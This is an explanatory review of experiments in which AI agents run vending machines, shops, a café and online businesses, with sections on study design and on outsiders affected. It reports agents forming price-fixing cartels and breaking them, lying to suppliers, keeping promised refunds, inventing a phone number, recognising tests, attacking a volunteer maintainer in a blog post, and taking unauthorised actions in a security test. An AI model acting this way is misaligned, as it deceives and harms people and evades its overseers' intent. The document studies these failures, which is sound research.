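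In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. The table combines the leaderboard with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and the July Arena results reported by TechFeed:

| Model | Average balance alone | Arena balance in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – |
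| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 (September) |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 (July) |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 (September) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 (July) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 (September) |

The two Arena rounds had different competitors, so a September balance can't be compared directly with one from July. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) misreports Opus 5's solo average as its Arena result.

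Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year. The best model makes about a quarter of that. The $63,000 is not a result that a person achieved in the simulation.

Some models also recognise the test they are taking. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th. The agent recognised the simulation and recalled from the paper that every product had a price elasticity and a normal price. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Recognising the simulation may have caused some of this caution, in which case the agent's score is weaker evidence of how it would run a real business.

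### Price-fixing and lies

In the July Arena, all the agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, which would give everyone a profit of at least 65 cents a bottle. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 to become the cheapest seller.

Competitors who make such agreements in the real world usually break the law. Andon Labs has found this behaviour in several models, though not in every new one:

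- Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival on a price for bottled water. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, it also promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then kept the money because "every dollar matters".
- Claude Opus 4.8 still joined some cartels but no longer deceived others or sought power as its predecessors had, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It also made less money.
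- Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper quote to put pressure on a supplier. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.
- In September, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus made up price histories, Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

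Opus 4.8's results suggest that honesty costs money, but Opus 5.5 later deceived its suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5. Andon Labs says that the top models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and to buy at good prices, either by negotiating hard or by finding better suppliers, and an agent can do these things without lying.

An agent that suspects its supplier is simulated may also lie more readily than it would to a person. But the AI Village's agents made false claims to real charities, so simulated counterparts can't fully explain the dishonesty.

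### Twenty machines and one warehouse

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent 20 vending machines in places such as factories, hotels and apartment buildings. Their results show which new problems come with having many sites, but not how performance changes as a business grows, because the number of machines is fixed.

The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and has 180 simulated days. It orders from 1,372 products, which arrive in a shared warehouse after about three days. Someone then has to take them to the machines, and each machine visited costs 35 yuan that day. The researchers compared five models with a simple program that forecasts demand from the last 30 days, keeps stock up to a calculated level and restocks each machine weekly:

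| Manager | Final net assets, in thousands of yuan |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Rule-based program | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

Every run made a profit, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program. The others often handled one task well at the expense of another. Sonnet wasted almost no stock, but its machines were empty on a quarter of the days. DeepSeek kept its machines stocked but sometimes paid for pointless visits. It once spent 35 yuan to add four items to a machine that had made about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit.

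Even GPT-6.1 Sol put some products in the wrong places. Swapping its existing product ranges between sites would have raised its expected profit by several percent, a larger gain than the rule-based program would have made by swapping its own.

The agents didn't clearly learn from experience either. Growth was slower near the end than near the start in 13 of 15 runs. GLM tried to place more units of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the mistake, and repeated the same four faulty instructions five days later. The researchers ran each model only three times, all in the same simulated world, so the ranking might change in a different world.

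### What the simulations leave out

The real businesses differed from these simulations in almost every way that affects profit:

| Feature | Simulations | Real businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A formula produces sales; Vending-Bench 2 adds refund demands | People haggle, play tricks or never come in |
| Suppliers | A model writes their emails, and some cheat by design | Real companies deliver what the agent ordered, even 3,000 gloves |
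| Physical stock | Moves on command; AutoVend charges for visits | Needs a person with a key, and food spoils |
| Law | Only the final balance or net assets count | Labour law, permits, and a company that is liable |
| Delay | The agent can skip to the next day | The agent waits, and every wake-up costs money |
| Attackers | Dishonest suppliers and, in the Arena, rivals | Also impostors, forgers and journalists |
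| Resets | Every run starts afresh | Losses remain, and customers remember what worked |

The first Vending-Bench predicted some failures well. Its agents lost track of deliveries, as Mona did at the café. They also escalated imaginary emergencies, and within weeks of the paper's release the office shop's agent was trying to email Anthropic's security team. The variation between runs was also a useful warning, because a real shop gets only one run.

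The first version of Vending-Bench didn't predict that the agent running the office shop would give things away, which was its most expensive habit. A formula stood in for the customers, so nobody could ask for a discount and no agent could grant one. The simulations also had no employees, so they couldn't have predicted Luna's reluctance to enforce its own lateness rule. Vending-Bench 2 includes refunds and dishonest suppliers, but these don't count as predictions because Andon Labs based them on its experience with real machines.

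Agents in the simulated Arena squeeze rivals and cheat suppliers, while those in the real shops were mostly too generous, possibly because the models and instructions differ. The Arena models are generally newer, and the Vending-Bench 2 instructions say that only the bank balance matters, while Mona's instructions told it to be friendly. Running the same model with the same instructions in both settings would help show whether the setting itself matters.

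AutoVend's demand formula is the best grounded in real data. Shi and colleagues derived it from six months of sales at 99 real machines and tested it on later weeks. It predicted total sales to within 0.7%, though its error for a single machine in a single week was about 47%. The agent sets the prices, and the figures for how customers react to them are untested assumptions.

### Why simulated profits don't pay for a shop

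GPT-6 Astra's profit of about $15,000 a year is about $41 a day. Even at the $10 an hour that the office shop's agent once offered a security guard, this would pay for only about four hours of work. The simulated machine has no staff, and its location costs $2 a day. A business with a barista or a shop assistant needs far higher sales to make a profit.

The simulations also use a formula to generate customer demand, so an agent that stocks popular products at sensible prices will make sales. Andon Market had to attract real customers, and a reporter who visited in September found none there.

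The score also leaves out the cost of running the model. Andon Labs says a run produces 60–100 million tokens of output, which would cost $600–$1,000 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million. GPT-6 Astra could afford that, but a weaker model perhaps could not.

Futurism called Claude Opus 4.6's simulated $8,000 a major improvement over the ruined newsroom shop. The newer model may well be better, but this comparison can't show that, because the agent in the simulation didn't have to deal with journalists presenting forged documents.

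At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs had newer models run real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes how three models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and a website. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. They came up with services such as same-day funeral programmes and overnight translation.

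All 15 lost money. The averages below come from the individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

| Model | Total sales made | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

The ranking rewards caution more than business skill, and an agent that spent nothing would have come first. Claude found the most customers. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026) puts Claude's revenue at $698, so Claude must have spent about $1,700. Human founders rarely make a profit in their first three days either, so the losses alone don't show that the ideas were bad. But these businesses needed no premises or staff, and they still had hardly any customers.

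### What self-support would mean

For an agent to support itself, its business has to cover all its costs:

surplus = sales − goods − wages − rent and fees − model costs − unpaid human help

The last item is the easiest to overlook. If the operator's employees spend ten hours a week correcting an agent's mistakes and the business doesn't pay for their time, the operator is subsidizing the business. The formula includes that work as an expense, valued at what it would cost to hire someone to do it.

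Andon Café has published more of these figures than most of the businesses, though the account is still far from complete. These are the known figures for about two months in 2026:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | About $9,000 |
| Payments to suppliers | About −$15,000 |
| Wages | Missing |
| Rent and fees | Missing |
| Model costs | Missing; in November they at least equalled sales on many days |
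| Unpaid help from Andon Labs | Missing; included finding the premises and signing the lease |
| Result | A loss of at least $6,000 |

Some of the supplier payments were for things the café will use for years, such as its stock of napkins. If only half of the $15,000 was for goods used in those two months, the café would have made $1,500 before the missing costs, or about $25 a day. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that would pay for an hour and a quarter of a barista's time each day. Better ordering would help, but the café mainly needs several times as many customers.

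### Agents that had to earn their keep

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) made self-support the agents' central problem. They ran six agents online for about twelve weeks, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave them no particular job. Each model call reduced an agent's budget, and an agent whose budget ran out would stop running, which the researchers call operational death.

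The researchers built their system on OpenClaw, whose standard instructions tell an agent not to pursue self-preservation. They removed this rule and told the agent it was artificial life. Self-initiated messages increased steeply afterwards. The researchers made several changes at around the same time and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the agents' own tendencies from that of the new wording.

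The agents' starting balance was $600, and none earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. Around day 79, an agent called sami published a short book of its essays, and six days later a stranger bought it for $5. This was the first income any of the agents earned by itself, and it equalled eight hours of the basic income.

The agents produced a lot of work, but finding people who would pay was much harder. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and each had its own website. CAPTCHAs and phone checks kept the agents off many services, and their mass posting got little response. Even the $5 depended on unpaid help from people, who created the agents' accounts and repaired failures.

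Early on, the heartbeat woke one agent every five minutes, and the agent spent most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. They conclude that a model that is good at solving assigned problems is much weaker at finding the problems it needs to solve to keep itself running. The experiment had no control group and the researchers kept changing the software, so this conclusion is a reasonable impression more than a measured result. It is consistent with the results from the 15 online businesses, whose agents also had to find their own customers.

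### Bargaining over colleagues' belongings

Agents did much better at trading when someone else had already found the buyers and sellers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade personal belongings on their behalf for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy. The agents, each with a budget of $100, then posted offers and haggled in Slack, and could not consult the employees.

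The company ran four versions of the market at once and revealed only afterwards which one was real. In the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and one of them bought an employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. People then met to hand over the goods.

In two of the other versions, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. Across all items, Opus agents sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less, a meaningful difference given the median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

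People did not seem to notice the difference. They gave deals by Opus and Haiku almost the same fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed versions, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. No goods changed hands in the mixed versions, so nobody lost money by having Haiku, and people may judge an imaginary sale less carefully than a real one.

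These agents did not have to support themselves, though Anthropic found that 46% of participants would pay for such a service. A 5% commission would have earned the agents about $200 in total, or $3 each, to pay for the interviews, the bargaining and the market itself. Anthropic had also removed many of the usual obstacles by recruiting the participants, giving them money to spend and promising that the exchanges would take place. The traders were colleagues, so they had good reason to bring the goods.

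### Will better and cheaper models close the gap?

Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record simulated profits on Vending-Bench 2 and finds an increase of $822 a month. At that rate, the best model would take almost five years to get from $15,500 to the $63,000 that a good human strategy might earn. Progress could speed up, but the trend itself doesn't support the forecast that models will soon be good and cheap enough for agents to run profitable businesses alone.

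Cheaper models would help most where an agent uses a lot of computation to handle small sums. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 used $2.20 of computation per research question to decide how to spend less than one cent on data and to write an answer. In AutoVend, the published ratios imply that GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $240 to run for 180 days, less than 1% of what it earned. The café would still have lost at least $6,000 in those two months if its model had been free.

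The opposite forecast is that demand, law, trust and physical work will keep people necessary. Some of these obstacles are less permanent than others. A company can lend an agent its legal identity, as Andon Labs did when it gave the 15 online businesses bank accounts. Digital products avoid most physical work. Trust may grow as models get better at rejecting forged documents and stop inventing facts, but Arena agents that lie to their suppliers are a reason for doubt.

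Demand looks like the hardest of the four. The online businesses had legal backing and needed little or no physical work, but they made only 12 sales between them. OpenLife's agents made one sale in twelve weeks. A better model can write better advertisements, but competitors can rent the same model, and customers who also have it may not need the product.

The forecasts also concern slightly different questions, because a business can cover its costs and still employ people, as most profitable cafés do. The first agents to cover all their costs will probably sell something digital to an established company's existing customers. An agent running a café will need a barista however capable its model is, so it has to attract enough customers to pay one.

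## What the experiments can establish, and their use in alignment research

Andon Café's results improved modestly after Andon Labs moved Mona from Gemini to GPT-5.5, but nobody can say how much the new model contributed. In a 2026 talk, Petersson pointed out that Gemini had run the café through its launch, when newspapers were writing about it, and that GPT took over a quieter business. GPT also inherited the café's stock, including 6,000 napkins that it didn't need to buy.

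Andon Market changed models more often. Between 4 March and 22 June 2026, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in turn, while the balance fell from about $100,000 to $66,612. The steepest drop was a rent payment that any model would have had to make. That leaves 512 sales for comparing three models, each of which ran in different weeks. The dates also support the reports that Opus 4.8, not Sonnet 4.6, recommended dismissing the employee in August.

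Neither business had a comparison, so people who judge the agents from the accounts don't know what another manager would have earned there. Mona's reasoning about the café's opening hours had a similar gap. When Petersson's team asked it to justify the hours, it answered that they were the best ones because there had been no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time.

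One run is enough to show that something can happen. For example, a single café experiment showed that an agent can order eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Finding out how often agents do this would take many runs, and finding out why would take runs that differ in only one respect. Testing the claim that newer models run shops better would therefore take many runs that differ only in the model.

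Published accounts also overrepresent strange behaviour. If an agent takes 4,000 actions in 100 days and 1% of them are odd, its operator has 40 odd episodes to choose from. A post about ten of them will make the agent look broken even though 99% of its actions were ordinary. Anthropic says that "many other such stories" arose in the second phase of its office shop, including attempts to buy gold bars below the market price, but it doesn't say how many there were or how it chose which ones to tell.

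Most of the people who publish these results gain from the attention. Anthropic sells the model, Andon Labs sells tests, and the AI Village needs viewers. A funny failure attracts more readers than a small profit, so this doesn't always push them towards reporting success. Few outsiders can check the results, which is a larger problem. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten open-world evaluations and found that the only write-ups often came from the experimenters.

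### Six changes and 64 possible shops

Anthropic changed at least six things between the two phases of its shop: the model, the instructions, the display of purchase costs, the customer records, the web browser and the CEO agent. If each change can be either made or left out, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible versions of the shop. A before-and-after comparison covers two of them, the version with none of the changes and the version with all six.

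Suppose that weekly profit rose by $150 and that the effects of the changes simply add up:

b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + b₅ + b₆ = $150

The profit figures show only the combined effect of the six changes. The CEO agent could have cost the shop $100 a week while the other changes brought in $250, and the total would be the same as if the CEO agent had no effect and the others brought in $150. Anthropic suspects something like the first case, but can't confirm it from these figures.

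Anthropic kept adjusting the setup and says the phases weren't clearly separated, so it saw more than two of the 64 possible configurations of the shop. Making six changes one at a time would produce seven configurations, but with each change, more time would have passed and customers would be more tired of asking for discounts.

Eight shops running at the same time would better separate the effects of the changes. Each change would be present in four shops and absent from the other four, and no two changes would always appear together. Comparing the two groups for each change would then give six separate estimates. This works only if the effect of each change doesn't depend on the others, but in a shop it does. For example, an instruction to research prices before quoting helps an agent much less if it has no browser.

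### Recording what people did

Human help is one more thing that differs between runs, and the usual descriptions are too short to show it. Kapoor and colleagues' survey gives the human role in Anthropic's shop as "monitoring", which could mean anything from reading logs to cancelling orders. A more useful record would answer five questions about each important episode, as in this table:

| | Office shop, second phase | Dismissal at Andon Market | AI Village fundraiser, 2026 |
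|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Anthropic | Andon Labs | AI Digest |
| Who chose the action? | The agents, but a person approved purchases | Luna, after two prompts from staff | The agents, within limits on contacting strangers |
| Who carried it out? | People bought, delivered and stocked the goods | Andon Labs | The agents |
| Who corrected it? | Staff and customers; number never disclosed | Andon Labs; number of earlier corrections never disclosed | An organiser, at least once; total never disclosed |
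| Who selected it for publication? | Anthropic; criteria never disclosed | Andon Labs; criteria never disclosed | AI Digest, though anyone could watch the agents live |

The gaps are all in the last two rows. Outsiders can usually find out who set the goal, but not how many mistakes people fixed without reporting them or how many uneventful weeks they left out of their accounts.

Kapoor and colleagues' experiment with the iPhone app shows how to fill in the fourth row. They counted five interventions. Four were due to Apple's rules, their own approval step or a software crash, and one was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details they had already given it. They say that blaming the crash on the software rather than the agent was a judgement call, which lets readers disagree.

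The number of messages a human sends an agent can be a misleading measure of how much the human directed the work. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for analysing the logs of long runs, which was built mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In its example, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent wrote a machine-learning paper, and its human operator sent it 57 messages, about one for every ten actions the main agent took. The operator was there to fix practical problems and did not direct the research, though the count alone could suggest close supervision. Somebody has to read the messages to know which kind of help they contained.

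### Better designs and what they cost

Running parallel copies is the obvious remedy, and for physical businesses it is expensive. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of businesses needed per group:

n ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

Here σ is the typical variation in profit between identical businesses, and δ is the difference the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance threshold. If luck alone makes cafés' two-month profits vary by $1,000, detecting a $1,000 difference between two models takes 16 cafés per model, or 32 in all. If each café lost as much as the one in Stockholm did in two months, the losses would total $192,000, not counting rent and wages.

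Running copies of an experiment is much cheaper when everything happens in software. The three mock markets in Project Deal cost Anthropic little more than the model fees. The company assigned models at random in two of them, so it could compare the same person's results with a stronger and a weaker agent. The stronger model completed about two more deals per person, a statistically significant difference. It also appeared seven percentage points more likely to sell any given item, but that difference was not significant, even with more than 500 items listed.

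*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), the largest trial of this kind, tested Javo, a sales chatbot, on 100 websites for 153 days. Software randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no chatbot, to Javo, or to GPT-5.2 behind an identical interface, and on 20 of the sites some visitors got human sales staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0%, but even with this many visitors the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.1% to 14.9%. Among visitors who chatted during staffed hours, 11.26% bought something or became a sales lead with Javo and 11.20% with human staff. Tannenbaum's company makes Javo, so an independent replication would be very useful.

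This design is hard to use in a long-running shop because customers affect one another. On a website, one conversation has little effect on the next, so each visitor can be treated as a separate observation. A shop agent serves every customer with the same memory, stock and bank account, and when one customer gets a discount, others soon ask for one too. The shop is therefore closer to one observation than to thousands, however many people it serves.

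Human-run comparisons cost least where people already do the job. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, describes a 17-day experiment in August 2024 with 647 randomly selected workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised an AI system on the chats it was eligible to handle, while the control group handled every chat themselves. Andon Labs, by contrast, would have to lease a second café and pay a manager. The expense would be justified if the aim is to learn whether Mona caused the losses, since a person might have lost money at the same location.

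Staggering a change across existing branches requires no additional shops. Anthropic's shop had branches in three cities, so the company could have introduced the required price checks in one city, in the second a month later, and then in the third. The drawback is that the last branch would keep making a mistake its operator knew how to fix. Three branches are also too few for firm conclusions. They can adopt a change in only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 different orders, so the order of the improvements would match the order of the changes by luck one time in six. With five branches, there would be 120 possible orders.

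Choosing the outcome measure before an experiment takes little effort. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows why it is needed. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates towards it. The versions differed in the model, the wording and the treatment of outliers, among other things. Depending on the version, a researcher could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect. Her template asks researchers to register the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for excluding data and the number of prompts they tried beforehand.

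Researchers running simulated towns have started to set rules before seeing the results. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), the researchers planned 30 runs for each of five conditions and decided beforehand to fall back to 15 if the runs cost too much. One run failed a check because 56 tourists arrived and the preregistered minimum was 56.5. Setting such a minimum in advance keeps researchers from choosing which runs to keep based on the results. The researchers also say that nine runs are too few to rely on differences between runs, so they compared runs that started from the same random seed, or moments within a single run.

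Surprises are much of the reason for opening a shop, and they can't be preregistered. Vaccaro's template allows for them by separating tests of a stated hypothesis from exploration. A shop's operator could preregister one or two measures, such as the bank balance after 90 days and the number of interventions, and report everything else as exploration.

Complete logs are easy to keep but take a long time to read. The run in *Transect* produced almost 13 million tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read them. The UK's AISI increasingly analyses logs as well as scores, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Its *Transect* tool uses language models to label what an agent was doing at each stage. Pilditch and colleagues, who developed the tool, warn that analysts can keep changing the labelling model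 or the categories until a finding appears, and that several models can agree on a wrong label. The tool therefore links every label to the original text so that a person can check it.

The most valuable part of these experiments may be a method that Andon Labs already uses. The company copies an agent's real history up to a chosen moment, then simulates what happens next as many times as it likes, as it did with the dismissal. It has also replayed an incident in which a listener asked Gemini's radio station for "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army, and the agent played it. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. Gemini sometimes noted the song's history and the need for care in its reasoning, then played it anyway.

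Replaying an incident many times gives a rough estimate of how often a model behaves the same way. A model that plays the song 11% of the time would have about a 5% chance of refusing 25 times in a row. Replays also cover only incidents somebody noticed. Petersson reports that agents seem least suspicious of the simulation during the first few turns.

### What real settings add for alignment research

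Alignment research is about getting AI systems to do what people intend, including when nobody is checking. Field experiments appeal to alignment researchers because scripted tests mostly find the failures their designers thought of. The iPhone app experiment wasn't planned as a test of honesty, but the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form required one, even though it had asked for help when it couldn't find its login details. Apple approved the app, and Kapoor and colleagues found the invented number only when they read the logs.

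Using real customers also removes an agent's excuse that the people it mistreats are simulated. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it "could reasonably skip" paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. A researcher can't tell from this whether it would cheat a real person. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, had already reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise evaluations. Petersson addresses this problem by putting agents in real businesses, where their mistakes affect real people.

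Sceptics can reply that the failures that matter most are too rare to count. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in 10,000 decisions. A shop agent that makes 4,000 decisions in 100 days has only a 33% chance of doing it even once:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

Two out of three shops would have no harm to report. But if copies of the same model make a million decisions a day for other companies, the harm will happen about 100 times a day.

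Causes are just as hard to isolate. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the phone number. The agent may have a tendency to make things up, or the instruction may just have been badly worded. Repeating the form task 25 times with and without the instruction would help to distinguish these explanations.

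Running an experiment in the real world doesn't guarantee that the agents believe it is real. During the AI Village's 2026 fundraiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a list of online discussions to avoid, to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky found a harmless origin for the phrase. The agent had marked those discussions in its notes because other agents were talking in circles, and when it later shortened the notes, it replaced that reason with a theory about its sanity. The word "simulation" in an agent's notes is therefore weak evidence that it suspects a test. By the same reasoning, when an agent in a simulated copy of Luna's shop told Petersson it was running a real store, that proved little about what it believed.

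As these experiments are publicized, more agents will suspect that they are being tested. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent about the evaluation partly because later models may come across published descriptions of such tests. A model that takes over Andon Market next year may have learned about Luna in training.

The sceptics are right that we can't conclude one model is safer than another because its shop had fewer problems over one summer. But designers of safeguards often need to know only that a failure is possible. A single forged board document was enough reason to want a way of checking documents, however often forgery happens. Field experiments are good at finding such failures, while replays and simulations are better at measuring them.

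### Findings that changed something

Findings most often led to changes in the same experiment. Anthropic introduced required checks for its shop agent. Andon Labs replaced Gemini at the café partly because it was easy to fool. For example, when a customer wrote that he had a 99% discount, Mona explained how a barista could apply it.

Some findings were used outside the original experiments. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that a second agent monitor long runs live, citing the AI Village's unsolicited emails and their own agent's invented phone number. They also warned Apple about automated app submissions four weeks before publishing, though they report no change in Apple's rules. Andon Labs turned the radio incident into a repeatable test and used its experience with real machines to design Vending-Bench 2. The company's tests are now part of at least some safety reviews. Anthropic's report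 on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on them, alongside sections on testing by the UK institute and by Apollo Research, another evaluator.

The best-documented change to a model came from a simulation, Vending-Bench. Andon Labs had reported that three Anthropic models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, deceived others and sought power in it. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 without a component that covered business skills and resistance to hostile agents, because it had found that the component contributed to misbehaviour. An Andon Labs founder wrote in a post collected on Backlist that the company's findings had played a small part in the change.

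Real shops may have contributed indirectly, because Andon Labs modelled the refund requests in Vending-Bench 2 on its real machines. But no source reports that Opus 4.6's broken refund promise influenced the training.

The more honest Opus 4.8 earned less in Andon Labs' tests, and the same founder said one of its faults was weak resistance to hostile agents. Claude Fable 5 went back to lying and colluding again, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does the most harm, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation. An experimenter could test this by giving agents opportunities to commit frauds that are equally harmful but differ in how easy they are to detect. This can be done in a simulation but not in a shop with real customers.

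## People and platforms that did not agree to take part

Many people in the experiments above had not agreed to take part. Anthropic's employees knew that an agent ran their office shop, and Freysa's players paid to attack it, but job applicants, suppliers and strangers with public email addresses became involved only because an agent dealt with them. An experimenter could hardly justify giving an agent chances to defraud real customers, who would not have agreed to it.

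| Who | What happened | What they lost |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | Luna interviewed some of them without saying it was an AI | Accurate information, and the choice to look elsewhere |
| Employees | Mona emailed regulators in their names | Control over statements made in their name |
| Suppliers | Mona sent urgent corrections to its own orders | Time, possibly money |
| Officials | Mona sent the police an unusable drawing | Working time |
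| Recipients of unsolicited messages | AI Village agents sent thank-you notes and, earlier, false claims | Time, accurate information |
| Volunteer software maintainers | Agents submitted code, and one agent attacked a maintainer in public | Free time, reputation |
| Platform users | Researchers posted AI-written comments under invented identities | Accurate information, and the choice of whom to talk to |

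Outsiders seldom lost money in the published accounts. They mostly lost time, which doesn't appear in any operator's figures.

Willison criticizes Andon Café because he considers it unethical to run experiments that "steal time from people". Mona, the café's AI agent, applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent it back. Mona also emailed suppliers with the subject "EMERGENCY" when it wanted to change an order. Willison wants a human to approve any outgoing action that affects others. His objection applies more strongly to the police than to the suppliers, because a supplier earns money from the café and can drop a troublesome customer, while an official has to deal with every application.

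The staff have more protection than anyone else in the table. As their legal employer, Andon Labs is responsible for their wages and rights, and it had the final say on the dismissal Luna recommended. But these protections begin only once someone is hired, so they don't cover an applicant who didn't know the interviewer was an AI.

### Thank-you notes at Christmas

On Christmas Day 2025, the AI Village's goal was to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank famous programmers. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the agent's steps from the Village's public logs. After writing to two other programmers, it picked Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and UTF-8, a standard way of encoding text. It found his email address in the public record of a code change and sent him six paragraphs of praise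 about six minutes later.

Pike published the email with a reply that condemned the AI industry for its use of resources and its effect on society. He wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes the Village's summary, which mentions complaints from two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, and hundreds of unsolicited emails. Rich Hickey received a similar Christmas email, signed Claude Haiku 4.5, and responded with *Thanks AI!*, a sarcastic letter of thanks to the industry.

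The email to Pike said it came from an AI. A notice at the bottom warned that conversations with the agent were public by default, so any reply from him would have become part of the published experiment. The signature named the model and the project but no person. Some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the Village.

Adam Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, responded that the agents needed email accounts because the project tests how well they do real-world tasks. He thought the emails had wasted very little time. The organisers still told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and Binksmith conceded that they should probably have done so during the earlier poverty goal. The Village had published an analysis of that episode in November, a month before Pike got his email.

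### An attack on a volunteer maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change meant to speed up matplotlib, a free charting program downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands the code to take responsibility for every contribution.

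The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions and personal information for material and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

In a follow-up post, Shambaugh explains that the maintainers had reserved the task for newcomers. He says he spent longer describing it than he would have spent doing it himself, because he wanted to train a future contributor. The maintainers later decided that the change wasn't worth making.

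About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. This is one person's impression, but it suggests the attack did some damage. The news site Ars Technica then published quotes he had never said, and admitted that an AI tool had made them up.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. According to the copy of Shambaugh's later post in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator called the project a "social experiment". The agent's job was to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing the post, but kept the agent running for six days after the post appeared. Shambaugh could not check this account.

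Shambaugh argues that it matters little whether a person ordered the attack, because either way somebody can now harass people easily and without being traced. That is largely true for the target, but ordered and unordered attacks need different remedies. Requiring operators to read posts before publication might stop a careless operator, but it would not stop one who wanted the attack. Shambaugh also discusses the case as a step towards blackmail, though the agent shamed him publicly and did not threaten to reveal anything unless he gave in.

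### A security test that reached outsiders

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. It did not intend to involve anyone outside the test. Its *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

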